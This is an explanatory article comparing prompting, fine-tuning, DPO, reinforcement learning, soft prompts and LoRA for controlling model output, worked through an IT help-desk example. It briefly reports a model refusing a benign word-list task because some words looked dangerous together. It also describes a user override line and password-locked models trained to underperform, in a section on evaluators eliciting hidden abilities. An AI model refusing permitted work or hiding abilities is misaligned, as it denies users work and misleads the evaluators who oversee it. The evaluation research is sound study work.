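# Fine-tuning and LoRA adapters compared with prompting for controlling language model outputs

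## Two ways to control what a language model writes

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers who build assistants, search tools and coding agents on such models usually want output that meets specific requirements, such as a set layout or a house style. They have two main ways to get it. Prompting means putting written instructions before the user's text, which leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a chosen set of data. Full fine-tuning may change all the numbers inside the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the common form that needs fewer computing resources, leaves those numbers unchanged and trains a small add-on.

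Prompting and fine-tuning act on the same calculation at different points, and many of the practical differences between them start there.

### What a model computes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that "learning" can be a single token but more often splits into "learn" and "-ing". A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens available to it. Llama 3, a model family from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

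Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a good model given "The capital of Germany is" should assign "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much lower one and "Paris" a much lower one still. These probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model.

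To produce an answer, software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this loop step by step. The software can pick the most likely token every time or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random draws, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

Write x for the text before the answer, y for an answer of m tokens, and θ for the weights. The probability of the whole answer is then a product:

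p(y | x; θ) = p(y₁ | x; θ) × p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁; θ)

A language model's probability of writing a given answer is the product of the probabilities it gives each token in turn. If those are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 for a three-token answer, the answer has probability 0.684. The product shrinks quickly as answers get longer, so a model that gives the correct next token a 99% probability at every step has only about a 37% chance of writing 100 tokens without an error. This matters when a long answer must follow an exact format.

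### Changing the text or changing the weights

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers, including instructions, examples, documents and the user's own words. In a chat product, the developer's part is the system prompt, which comes first and is meant to govern the whole conversation. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter gives an example that makes a chatbot talk like a pirate. The chapter also shows how software joins the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one sequence of tokens, with special tokens to mark where each part begins and whose it is. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

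Call the developer's added text c. Prompting replaces p(y | x; θ) with

p(y | c, x; θ)

The weights θ are the same as before, and only the condition has changed. Fine-tuning replaces θ with new weights θ′, so that the model computes

p(y | x; θ′)

Fine-tuning changes the model's answer to x without adding any text to x. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compare fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, to an open-book one. Language models are commonly scored by their loss, which falls as the model gives the correct text more probability. But Ghosh, Das and colleagues warn that a lower loss for the fine-tuned or the prompted model does not show that it has learned the task better, because the two differ in both weights and input. They propose checking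 whether each model gives correct strings a higher probability than incorrect ones that closely resemble them.

A developer can also combine the two methods, which gives p(y | c, x; θ′). *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) points out that a fine-tuned model still runs on a prompt that somebody has to maintain. It also says that prompting searches among the behaviors a fixed model can reach, while fine-tuning changes which behaviors those are. This distinction is helpful as long as "reach" is a matter of degree, because a standard language model gives every token some probability above zero, so almost any text is reachable in principle. In practice, a developer cares whether some prompt makes the wanted answer likely.

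Prompting works as well as it does because the model's maker has already fine-tuned the model to follow instructions. A base model, which has only had its initial training on a large collection of documents, tends to continue a prompt in the style of those documents. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may add more quiz questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the base version of Llama 3.1 405B completing a sentence about the American president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues into unrelated web text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

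### A help-desk assistant

Suppose a firm wants an assistant for its internal IT help desk. Staff send in short written requests, called tickets. The assistant must sort each ticket into one of the firm's own categories, answer in a fixed format that the ticketing software can read, and keep a set tone. This job is useful for comparing methods because each part is assessed differently. A category is right or wrong, a program can check the format, and assessing tone takes judgement.

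For the categories, the firm can borrow the eight labels in the public dataset that Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, used. The definitions and tickets below are made up. A prompt for the job could read:

```
You handle IT tickets from our own staff.

Choose exactly one category: Access, Administrative rights,
Hardware, HR Support, Internal Project, Miscellaneous, Purchase,
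Storage. "Access" means log-ins and permissions for systems we
already use. "Administrative rights" means installing software or
changing settings on a computer. Use "Miscellaneous" only if
nothing else fits.

Answer in two lines and write nothing else. The first line is
CATEGORY: and the category. The second is REPLY: and one or two
sentences to the sender. Be calm and courteous. Make no promises
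about timing.

Example: for the ticket "The left half of my screen is black",
write
CATEGORY: Hardware
REPLY: Thank you for reporting this. A technician will contact
you about a repair.
```

The software adds each new ticket after this text. Anthropic's *Ticket routing* guide contains a longer prompt built the same way, with a role, a list of permitted labels, an output format and several worked examples. The prompt also has the model write its reasoning before the label, in a separate field that the software can discard.

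A training example for the same job pairs an input with the answer the firm would have wanted. The input might be the ticket "The installer for the drawing program wants an administrator password." The target answer is then:

```
CATEGORY: Administrative rights
REPLY: Thank you for your request. The IT team will review it
and contact you about the installation.
```

Each example in the training file takes up one line, with a role attached to each piece of text. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide and Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) both use this layout, and Microsoft's sample also includes a short system prompt. The example contains no rule, so the model has to learn the distinction between "Access" and "Administrative rights", which the prompt explains in two sentences, from many tickets in each category.

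*TeleDoCTR* (2026), a system for telecommunications trouble tickets, works this way. Its developers used LoRA to train a model to write the name of the responsible team as its next tokens.

### Three training signals

An approved answer is one kind of training data, and there are two others in wide use. For the administrator-password ticket, they compare like this:

| Training signal | What one training item contains |
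|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The ticket and one approved answer |
| Preference training | The ticket, a better answer and a worse one, such as the right category with the reply "Ask your manager." |
| Reinforcement learning | The ticket and a way to score attempts, such as a point for the right category and a point for a valid format |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the approved answer. The loss to be lowered is the sum of minus log p over the tokens of that answer:

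loss = −log p(y₁ | x; θ) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) − … − log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁; θ)

For the three-token answer above, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the negative natural logarithms add up to 0.105 + 0.223 + 0.051, or about 0.38. A token with a probability of only 0.01 would add 4.6. Much of the early correction therefore goes to tokens to which the model gave a low probability, such as those in the firm's odd category names. For each weight it may change, the training program works out which small change would lower the loss. It makes these changes and moves on to more examples. The ticket's tokens do not count towards the loss, as the RLHF Book explains, because the aim is to learn the replies, not to predict what users will ask.

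The examples can come from human experts or from a stronger model. OpenAI requires at least 10, reports improvements with 50 to 100 examples, and advises developers to start with 50 good ones. If those make no difference, it recommends rethinking the task or the prompt before collecting more. One weakness of the loss formula is that it treats both a misfiled ticket and a harmless change of wording as unlikely tokens, without marking the misfiling as the worse mistake.

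Preference training supplies some of that missing information by contrast. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It keeps a copy of the starting model for reference and measures how training has changed the probability of each answer relative to that copy. Let G be the logarithm of that ratio for the better answer and B the same for the worse one. The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(β × (G − B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

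The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses β. Before training, G and B are both zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, G − B is 1.39. With β at 1, the loss has then dropped to 0.22 and can't fall much further, but with β at 0.1 it is still 0.63, so training continues to move the two probabilities apart. This is why OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) describes a high β as conservative and a low one as aggressive.

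The loss depends only on the gap between G and B, so it can fall even while the better answer becomes less likely, if the likelihood of the worse one drops even more. Lambert describes a variant that guards against this by adding the supervised loss on the better answer. OpenAI suggests using thousands to tens of thousands of pairs and doing supervised fine-tuning first. It recommends DPO for adjusting tone and politeness, but advises against it for teaching a completely new task.

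Reinforcement learning needs no approved answers. The model makes its own attempts, called rollouts, and a program, a person or another model scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In one popular version, group relative policy optimization, the model makes several attempts at the same ticket. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of four attempts finds the right category and scores 1, while the others score 0. The successful attempt gets a value of +1.73 and the failures get −0.58 each, so training adjusts the weights to favor the success. If all four fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the ticket. OpenAI accordingly lists tasks at which a model has no initial skill as a poor fit for reinforcement learning.

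For the help desk, a program can score the category and the format, but tone needs a human rater or a model acting as judge. One way to build such a judge is to train a scoring model on preference pairs. Classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this, then uses the scores to train the language model. Preference pairs can also be used for DPO. Zeng and colleagues note that a set of approved answers usually costs more to obtain than preference data, which is one reason model makers use both kinds of data.

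### KL divergence

A scoring rule is rarely a perfect statement of what the developer wants, and a model that chases the score too hard can drift into strange text. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for straying from the original model. Training then maximizes

average score − β × D(new ‖ old)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is the sum over all outcomes of

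P(outcome) × log(P(outcome) / Q(outcome))

Take a ticket for which only two labels are in play. The old model gives "Access" 0.9 and "Administrative rights" 0.1, and the new model gives each 0.5. Then

D(new ‖ old) = 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

If both models gave the same probabilities, the divergence would be 0. If the old model had given "Administrative rights" a probability of only 0.01, the divergence would be 1.61. The penalty is largest when the new model often writes something that the old one almost never would.

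The divergence changes when the two distributions swap places, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. For the same pair, D(old ‖ new) is 0.37. Lambert shows that this order also distinguishes supervised fine-tuning from reinforcement learning with the penalty. Supervised fine-tuning amounts to minimizing the divergence with the distribution of approved answers first and the model second. Its samples come from the dataset, however far that is from anything the model would write by itself. Reinforcement learning with the penalty puts the model first and measures it against an ideal version of the old model that favors high-scoring answers. The samples are then the model's own attempts, which keeps each step close to what it already does.

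There are too many possible answers to compute the divergence exactly, so practitioners estimate it. They sample many answers from the new model, subtract the old model's log probability for each answer from the new model's, and average the differences. This estimate is useful even when training uses no penalty. Lambert describes experiments in which the divergence on the new task's inputs closely tracked how much performance a model had lost on its old tasks.

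### Yardsticks

KL divergence measures how much a model's output distribution has changed, but a large change may be good or bad. To choose between prompting and fine-tuning, developers need measures that more directly reflect what they want the model to do.

Gupta trained and prompted various models on a set of 47,837 tickets and compared them on the same 1,000 tickets. DistilBERT, a small language model that he fine-tuned to pick a ticket's category, got 87.9% right. The best prompted model, Claude Haiku 4.5, got 47.7%. An appendix to *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) has similar figures for a separate test on 200 IT tickets. GPT-4.1 with a prompt got 36% to 41% right, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies got 88%.

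Those gaps mostly reflect how much information each method had. Gupta's trained models had 33,486 labelled tickets. His prompts had the label names and at most 24 examples, with no definitions, and he points out that labels such as "Internal Project" are ambiguous without them. A word-frequency classifier that he trained on the same tickets reached 84.7%, so most of the advantage did not depend on fine-tuning a neural network. The prompted models were also small or dated. The result shows that thousands of labelled tickets help a great deal when the categories are a firm's own. It does not show how well a strong model would do with a prompt that defines the categories, like the one above. Microsoft compares a language model before and after fine-tuning, and reports that accuracy rose from 70–80% to 88–95%, but it does not describe the test behind these ranges.

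Consistency is separate from average accuracy, because an assistant can be right on average and still treat similar tickets differently or occasionally break the format. Anthropic suggests rerunning a standard set of tickets periodically and aiming for at least 95% agreement. When Gupta added examples to the prompt for a small Llama 3 model, it often opened with a chatty sentence and reached its token limit before giving the label. His software could not read about 15% of its outputs. *From Instruction to Output* (2026), a survey of prompting, describes fine-tuning as generally more consistent, though it requires more computing and data. Small differences call for caution, because GPT-4.1 scored 41%, 36% and 41% in three runs of one prompt in *LLM Readiness Harness*, and with 200 tickets a run, chance alone could produce that spread.

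The two methods can also be compared by how well they resist users who try to override the developer's rules. For example, a ticket may end with "Skip the form and just give me the password." The developer's c and the user's x are in the same sequence of tokens, and the formula gives neither priority. Any authority the system prompt has comes from how the model's maker trained the model to treat the markers. Fine-tuning takes the firm's rules out of the text, where a user could dispute them, but the ticket still affects the answer and may still lead the model to break the rules.

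A prompt affects only the conversations that contain it, but training on help-desk tickets changes the behavior of the whole model, including outside the task. The fine-tuned model may also write worse code or reply differently to an employee in distress, and a test set of only tickets would not detect either change.

Ghosh and colleagues note that fine-tuning is expensive during training, while examples in a prompt are expensive every time the model runs. Which method is cheaper therefore depends partly on the number of tickets per month, and also on how much work it takes to collect and label data.

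Finally, prompting is easier to reverse than fine-tuning. A developer can delete a sentence from a prompt, and the model will generate its next answer without it. To undo fine-tuning, the developer restores the old weights or, with LoRA, detaches the adapter. Either step removes everything the model learned in that training, so removing just one learned behavior usually means correcting the data and training again. A firm that tunes a model on a vendor's platform also depends on how long the vendor supports the service and the base model. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. New users can no longer join, and OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* page gives January 6, 2027 as the last day on which eligible customers can start a training job. Models already tuned stop working when their base models shut down, which for GPT-4.1 is January 14, 2027. A help desk using a tuned GPT-4.1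 would then have to train a replacement elsewhere or go back to a prompt.

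## How far a prompt can steer a fixed model

A developer can rewrite a prompt in minutes and test it immediately, so prompting is usually the first thing to try. How much it can achieve depends largely on what training has already put into the model.

### Why prompts work

Models follow instructions because their makers have fine-tuned them to do so, in a stage called post-training. In the same stage, makers train models to prioritize some instructions over others. *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describes one way to do this. When instructions were compatible, the researchers split a request into parts, spread these over the system prompt and the user's message, and trained the model to satisfy all of them. When a user's message contradicted the developer's instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the contradicting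 text. For the ticket that ends with "Skip the form and just give me the password", the target would be the reply to the ticket without that sentence. The trained model also resisted types of attack that weren't in its training data. Such training makes users less likely to succeed in overriding the developer's instructions, but it can't rule this out.

A developer who relies on a prompt is therefore also relying on somebody else's fine-tuning, which can work against the prompt. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave open models a system prompt that described a student who struggles with maths. Qwen 2.5 14B still solved 91% of a set of school problems, compared with 92.5% when it played a strong student. Its training to be helpful and correct had left it unable to play a weak student. But the prompt alone lowered Olmo 3.1 32B's score from 89% to 19%.

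The remedy that Dong and colleagues propose needs no training. For each token, the software runs the model once with the developer's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". It then combines the two sets of logits, which are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities:

combined = developer + α × (developer − default)

Suppose a model playing a six-year-old has to choose between an exact melting point and "really hot". Under the default prompt, the exact figure leads by 6 logits, for a probability of 99.8%. Under the child prompt, it leads by 2, for a probability of 88%. With α at 1, the combined lead is 2 + (2 − 6) = −2, and the probability of the exact figure drops to 12%.

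Qwen's score as a weak student fell to 11% with α at 2. When Llama 3.1 8B was told to answer questions in one field only, setting α to 1 increased the share of off-topic questions it refused from 18% to 61%. As a side effect, the share of questions it accepted within its field fell from 99% to 73%.

### Wording and format

Details that a human reader would ignore could strongly affect older models' output. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as spacing, separators and capital letters, and accuracy on some models shifted by as much as 76 percentage points.

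Eliav tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each had to write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules, and a program checked whether the essay followed them. Eliav presented the same rules as plain text, flowing prose, a table, or markdown with headings and bullets. No format was consistently best, and for most models the differences were a few percentage points at most. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash. When it was given 40 rules, the share it followed was 18 percentage points lower with prose than with plain text. Its visible output was often a fragment of its own rule-checking, with no essay.

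Moving the 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. So advice about layout or placement that holds for one model may be wrong for another, and a firm that switches models should test its prompts again.

### Many instructions at once

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called IFScale. It gives a model a list of 10 to 500 words, asks for a business report that includes each one exactly, and counts how many appear. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when given 500. The two strongest were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They stayed near perfect up to about 150 words and then declined. GPT-4.1 declined at a steady rate as the list grew, while GPT-4o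 declined early. At 150 to 200 words, most models were more likely to include words near the top of the list.

Newer models have surpassed these figures. Arize, a firm that sells monitoring software, reran the test and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). Current models included all 500 words, so Arize made the lists longer. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750, but GPT-5.5 still included 99% of 5,000. Some models also failed in new ways. Claude Opus 4.7 refused lists in which certain words looked dangerous together, and on the longest lists Gemini 3.1 Pro used its whole output for reasoning and wrote little or no report.

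An instruction to include a word is unusually easy to follow, because a single mention satisfies it. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tests prompts that combine up to 12 of 36 kinds of constraint, such as an exact number of paragraphs, sentences in alphabetical order or a ban on one letter. GPT-5.5 was again the best model, but it met all the constraints less than half the time when given seven. Vasileva attributes the decline to the number of constraints, because compliance fell to the same low level for easy and hard sets as more were added.

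When given eight constraints, the 15 models met each one about 41% of the time, but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. If a model meets each constraint with probability p and failures are independent, it meets all k constraints with probability pᵏ. At 95% per constraint, the chance of meeting all of them is 66% for eight constraints and under 2% for 80. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, so removing a constraint that seems to clash with another helps little. Asking for a plan first didn't help either. Allowing five attempts and counting any success raised the workable number of constraints by only one or two. Models did worst on constraints that they had to track through the whole answer, such as word counts. Adding constraints hardly increased their failures at producing a set data format.

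Eliav's rules were closer to a real style guide. Five of them fixed the length, number of paragraphs, first word, closing sentence and use of exclamation marks, and the rest named words to include or avoid. The share of essays that broke no rule still fell quickly:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
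| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

The help-desk prompt has about eight rules, most as simple as starting a line with a fixed word, so these results don't imply that it would fail. The results matter more to a firm that adds a rule after every complaint. Fine-tuning can raise the limit. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes RECAST, a project whose developers trained models on examples with many constraints from real prompts, which improved the models' ability to follow complex instructions.

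### Long conversations

The system prompt stays at the start of a conversation, and its influence can weaken as the conversation grows. Li and colleagues measured this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024). Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 drifted noticeably from their system prompts within eight rounds, and the model's attention to the prompt faded as the dialogue got longer. Those models are now old, but *Instruction Capacity* still lists the course of a dialogue among the factors that weaken instruction following.

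Instructions that arrive in pieces cause a related problem. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) compared complete requests with the same requests spread over several messages. Across 15 models and six tasks, performance was on average 39% lower when the requests were split. Models tended to guess early and then keep that guess. Putting all the pieces into one message removed most of the loss, which suggests that a help desk should collect the details of a ticket before it asks the model for a final answer.

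The length of a prompt alone can also affect a model's answers. Eliav gave models fictional reference texts of up to 512,000 tokens and asked about facts in them. Recall was almost perfect up to 64,000 tokens. When a question contained a false premise, models near their length limit rarely agreed with it, but they often declined to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 90% of the time at 128,000 tokens, up from 0% at 2,000.

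### Soft prompts

A model converts each token into a vector, or list of numbers, before processing it. A written prompt can only use the vectors of tokens in the vocabulary, whereas a soft prompt is a short series of vectors that can take any values. Training adjusts these vectors on examples, as fine-tuning would adjust weights, while the model's own weights stay frozen. In the notation used earlier, the model computes p(y | s, x; θ), where s is the trained soft prompt and θ is unchanged.

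*Prefix-Tuning* (2021) introduced a stronger form of soft prompt, which inserts trained vectors at every layer as well as at the input. It ranks full prefixes as the most expressive method, followed by vectors trained only at the input, then written prompts. Soft prompts are hard to read and work only with the model they were trained on. Training one also requires access to the model's internals, which vendors of closed models rarely give.

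A soft prompt can be as small as a single new word. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, added the token "~short" to the vocabulary of Mistral 7B and trained only its vector of 4,096 numbers. Users could end a question with "Give me a ~short answer." They trained a second token, "~kidmode", for answers that suit children. They also trained a LoRA adapter of 3,407,872 numbers for each style.

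| Method | Mean length with "~short" | Suitability for children with "~kidmode", out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 303 words | 3.0 |
| Written instruction | 55 words | 6.9 |
| New token | 53 words | 6.1 |
| LoRA | 346 words (median 76) | 5.7 |

The LoRA average is high because that model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Park and colleagues say they did not look for good LoRA settings, so the comparison doesn't show that LoRA is worse. When the style was easy to describe, an ordinary written instruction did about as well as training. One practical advantage of the new word over the adapters is that the model behaves normally whenever the word is absent.

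### What a prefix cannot change

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) examines what any prefix, written or trained, can do to a model with fixed weights. The analysis concerns attention, the step in which each position in the text gathers information from earlier positions. The model scores every earlier position, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and averages the information from those positions, weighted by their shares.

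Suppose a position gives three words of a ticket shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A prefix now enters and attracts half of the attention. The shares of the ticket's words become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Each is half what it was, so the ratio is still 6 : 3 : 1. If a is the share that the prefix takes, t the old result and v the vector that the prefix contributes, the new result is

a × v + (1 − a) × t

A prefix pulls an attention layer's output towards a fixed vector, whatever the input is. It can't change how much attention the layer gives one input word relative to another. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the weights that produce the attention scores.

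Petrov and colleagues trained a tiny model to sort numbers in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a trained prefix got 0%. The model had learned to look for the smallest numbers first, and no prefix could reverse that. When they trained a model on four tasks at once without telling it which one to do, a prefix could select any of them with at least 90% accuracy. A prefix could also combine two skills the model already had, and reached 93% on sorting the numbers and adding one to each. A prefix failed on a new task, counting how often each number occurred, while the smallest possible LoRA adapter, with exactly as many trained parameters as the prefix, got 92%.

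The limit on attention holds exactly only in the first layer. By the second layer, the representations of the ticket's words already contain information from the prefix, so their relative shares of attention can change, though less freely than under full fine-tuning. The experiments used toy models, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits apply to large ones.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit using probability theory in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They trained small networks to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. For an ideal predictor, a prompt is evidence about which coin is in use. After 20 heads in 100 flips, the predictor puts the chance of heads at 21/102, or about 0.21, so a suitable prompt can make it expect a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. No prompt can make it expect a coin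 whose chance of heads is either 20% or 80%, because more evidence always narrows the estimate to a single value. Even soft prompts failed to produce this two-coin expectation, but changing the weights worked.

### A prompt as a program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that one fixed transformer, the design behind most language models, can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. The prompt is a program made of simple commands, such as "write a 1" or "move one cell left". The model carries them out one at a time and records every step in its output.

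Qiu and colleagues designed that transformer's weights for the purpose, but ordinary models can do something similar. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) found a system prompt that made Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly apply all 2,027 rules of a simple universal computer. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) reports the same result for a Llama 4 model with a set of 1,857 rules.

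Both sets of results can hold because they rest on different assumptions about the weights. Petrov and colleagues show that a prefix can't add an attention pattern that a model lacks. But a model that can already follow elementary commands doesn't need a new pattern for each new task, since it can break the task into steps it can already perform and read its intermediate output between them. The sorting model lacked this general skill, but large language models have it to some degree, which helps explain why a prompt can get them to do many tasks that nobody trained them for.

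A task that is computable in principle may also take a huge number of tiny steps, and even rare errors add up over them, as they do over the tokens of a long answer. Finding the right prompt can be difficult too. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best written prompt for a given model and task is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. Automatic search can still find good prompts, but it can't guarantee the best one.

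The number of possible prompts also limits what prompting can do. With a vocabulary of three tokens, a developer has only three one-token prompts. There are 27 ways to assign a one-token answer to each of three one-token questions, so no one-token prompt can produce most of them. Longer prompts offer more choices, but Yu and colleagues prove that a prompt extremely long compared with the answer overwhelms the question's influence on that answer. The theorem describes what happens as lengths grow without limit, so it doesn't imply that a system prompt of a few thousand tokens makes a model ignore a one-line ticket.

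### Does fine-tuning teach or draw out?

If prompts mostly select skills that a model already has, fine-tuning might often do the same. Zhou and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in *LIMA* (2023). They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in its initial training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers. Human raters judged the fine-tuned model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

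If that is right, a good prompt should be able to replace the fine-tuning. Later in 2023, Lin and colleagues tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* with URIAL, a method that gives a base model a short system prompt and three fixed example conversations. On their own test, strong base models with this prompt came close to fine-tuned versions and sometimes beat them. They also compared a base Llama 2 model with its chat version token by token. At about 78% of positions, the chat model's token was also the base model's most likely token. Most of the clear differences were stylistic, such as transitions and safety warnings.

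The token comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because at every position the base model was given the good answer that the chat model had written so far and only had to continue it. A few different tokens near the start can determine whether the rest of an answer is an explanation, a refusal or off topic.

Two papers from 2024 found limits to the hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues, in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, found that URIAL fell short of ordinary fine-tuning on an established test of conversation, especially with stronger base models. More and better examples narrowed the gap. Raghavendra and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned models on growing amounts of data. A handful of examples was enough to set the style, but scores in mathematics and multi-step reasoning kept rising with more examples. The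 hypothesis therefore fits tone and format much better than skill at hard tasks. For the help desk, it suggests that a prompt may be enough to get the two-line reply, but the model still needs to be given the firm's private meaning of "Internal Project".

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Whether training adds ability is a sharper question for reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They let models try each problem k times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given many attempts, often hundreds.

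In a made-up example, a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 1% before training. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

| Average share of problems solved | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it has also narrowed the range of problems the model can solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning methods they tested mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already produce. They found that training on a stronger model's answers could add new solutions.

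Others dispute this reading. Wen and colleagues argued later in 2025 that base models often reach a right answer through wrong reasoning when they get enough attempts. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained models outperformed the base models even with many attempts. In *ProRL*, also from 2025, Liu and colleagues trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it had.

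Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. The starting model could in principle produce almost any correct solution, because it gives almost any text a probability above zero. A user who samples many times can find a solution with a probability of one in a thousand, but not one in a trillion, so training that makes the rarer solution common has in practice added an ability. Long training can do this in stages, as success on easier problems makes partial solutions to harder ones more likely. The results of Yue and colleagues are best read as applying to fairly short training runs on particular models.

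### Why evaluators also fine-tune

When evaluators prompt a model to test it for dangerous abilities, a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the prompt was poor, or that post-training taught the model to refuse or hold back. The score is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do. Anyone who can download the weights can also train the model further, so evaluators need to know what abilities a modest amount of training would bring out.

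In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough, and it sometimes unlocked abilities in other areas. When they had no demonstrations but could score the model's attempts, reinforcement learning often worked too.

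A high score after fine-tuning is also ambiguous, because the training may have taught the ability that the evaluator wanted to measure. If a few dozen examples are enough to produce the score, the model probably had the ability already. A score that takes many thousands of examples is better evidence of what the model could learn than of what it could do before training.

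## How LoRA changes a model by training few numbers

Fine-tuning can change how much attention a layer gives one input word relative to another, which a prefix can't do directly. But training every weight takes several times as much memory as running the model. LoRA needs far less, because it trains only an adapter, a small set of numbers that adds a correction to the frozen weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced the method at Microsoft in *LoRA* (2021).

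### The calculation

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are tables of numbers. A layer takes a list x of k numbers, multiplies it by a matrix W with d rows and k columns, and gets a list of d numbers, Wx. Full fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where ΔW is a table of changes as large as W. LoRA instead builds the changes from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product has the same shape as W. The developer chooses the rank r, often between 8 and 64, and the constant α, which sets the strength of the correction. Here is a product of rank 1 for a matrix with three rows and three columns:

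```
B = 2      A = 1  3  -1      B × A = 2  6  -2
    0                                0  0   0
    1                                1  3  -1
```

Six numbers determine all nine changes, but every row of the result is a multiple of the single row of A, so most tables of nine changes are impossible. At rank 2, each row can be a different mixture of the two rows of A, and at rank 3 any table is possible.

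The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A have 4,096 × 16 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the matrix's weights. At rank 1, they have 8,192 numbers together, and at rank 256 they have 2,097,152, or 12.5%.

Training adjusts numbers by their gradients, which show how the loss would respond to a small change in each. Write G for the table of gradients that full fine-tuning would use for W. The rules of calculus then give

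gradient for B = (α / r) × G × Aᵀ

gradient for A = (α / r) × Bᵀ × G

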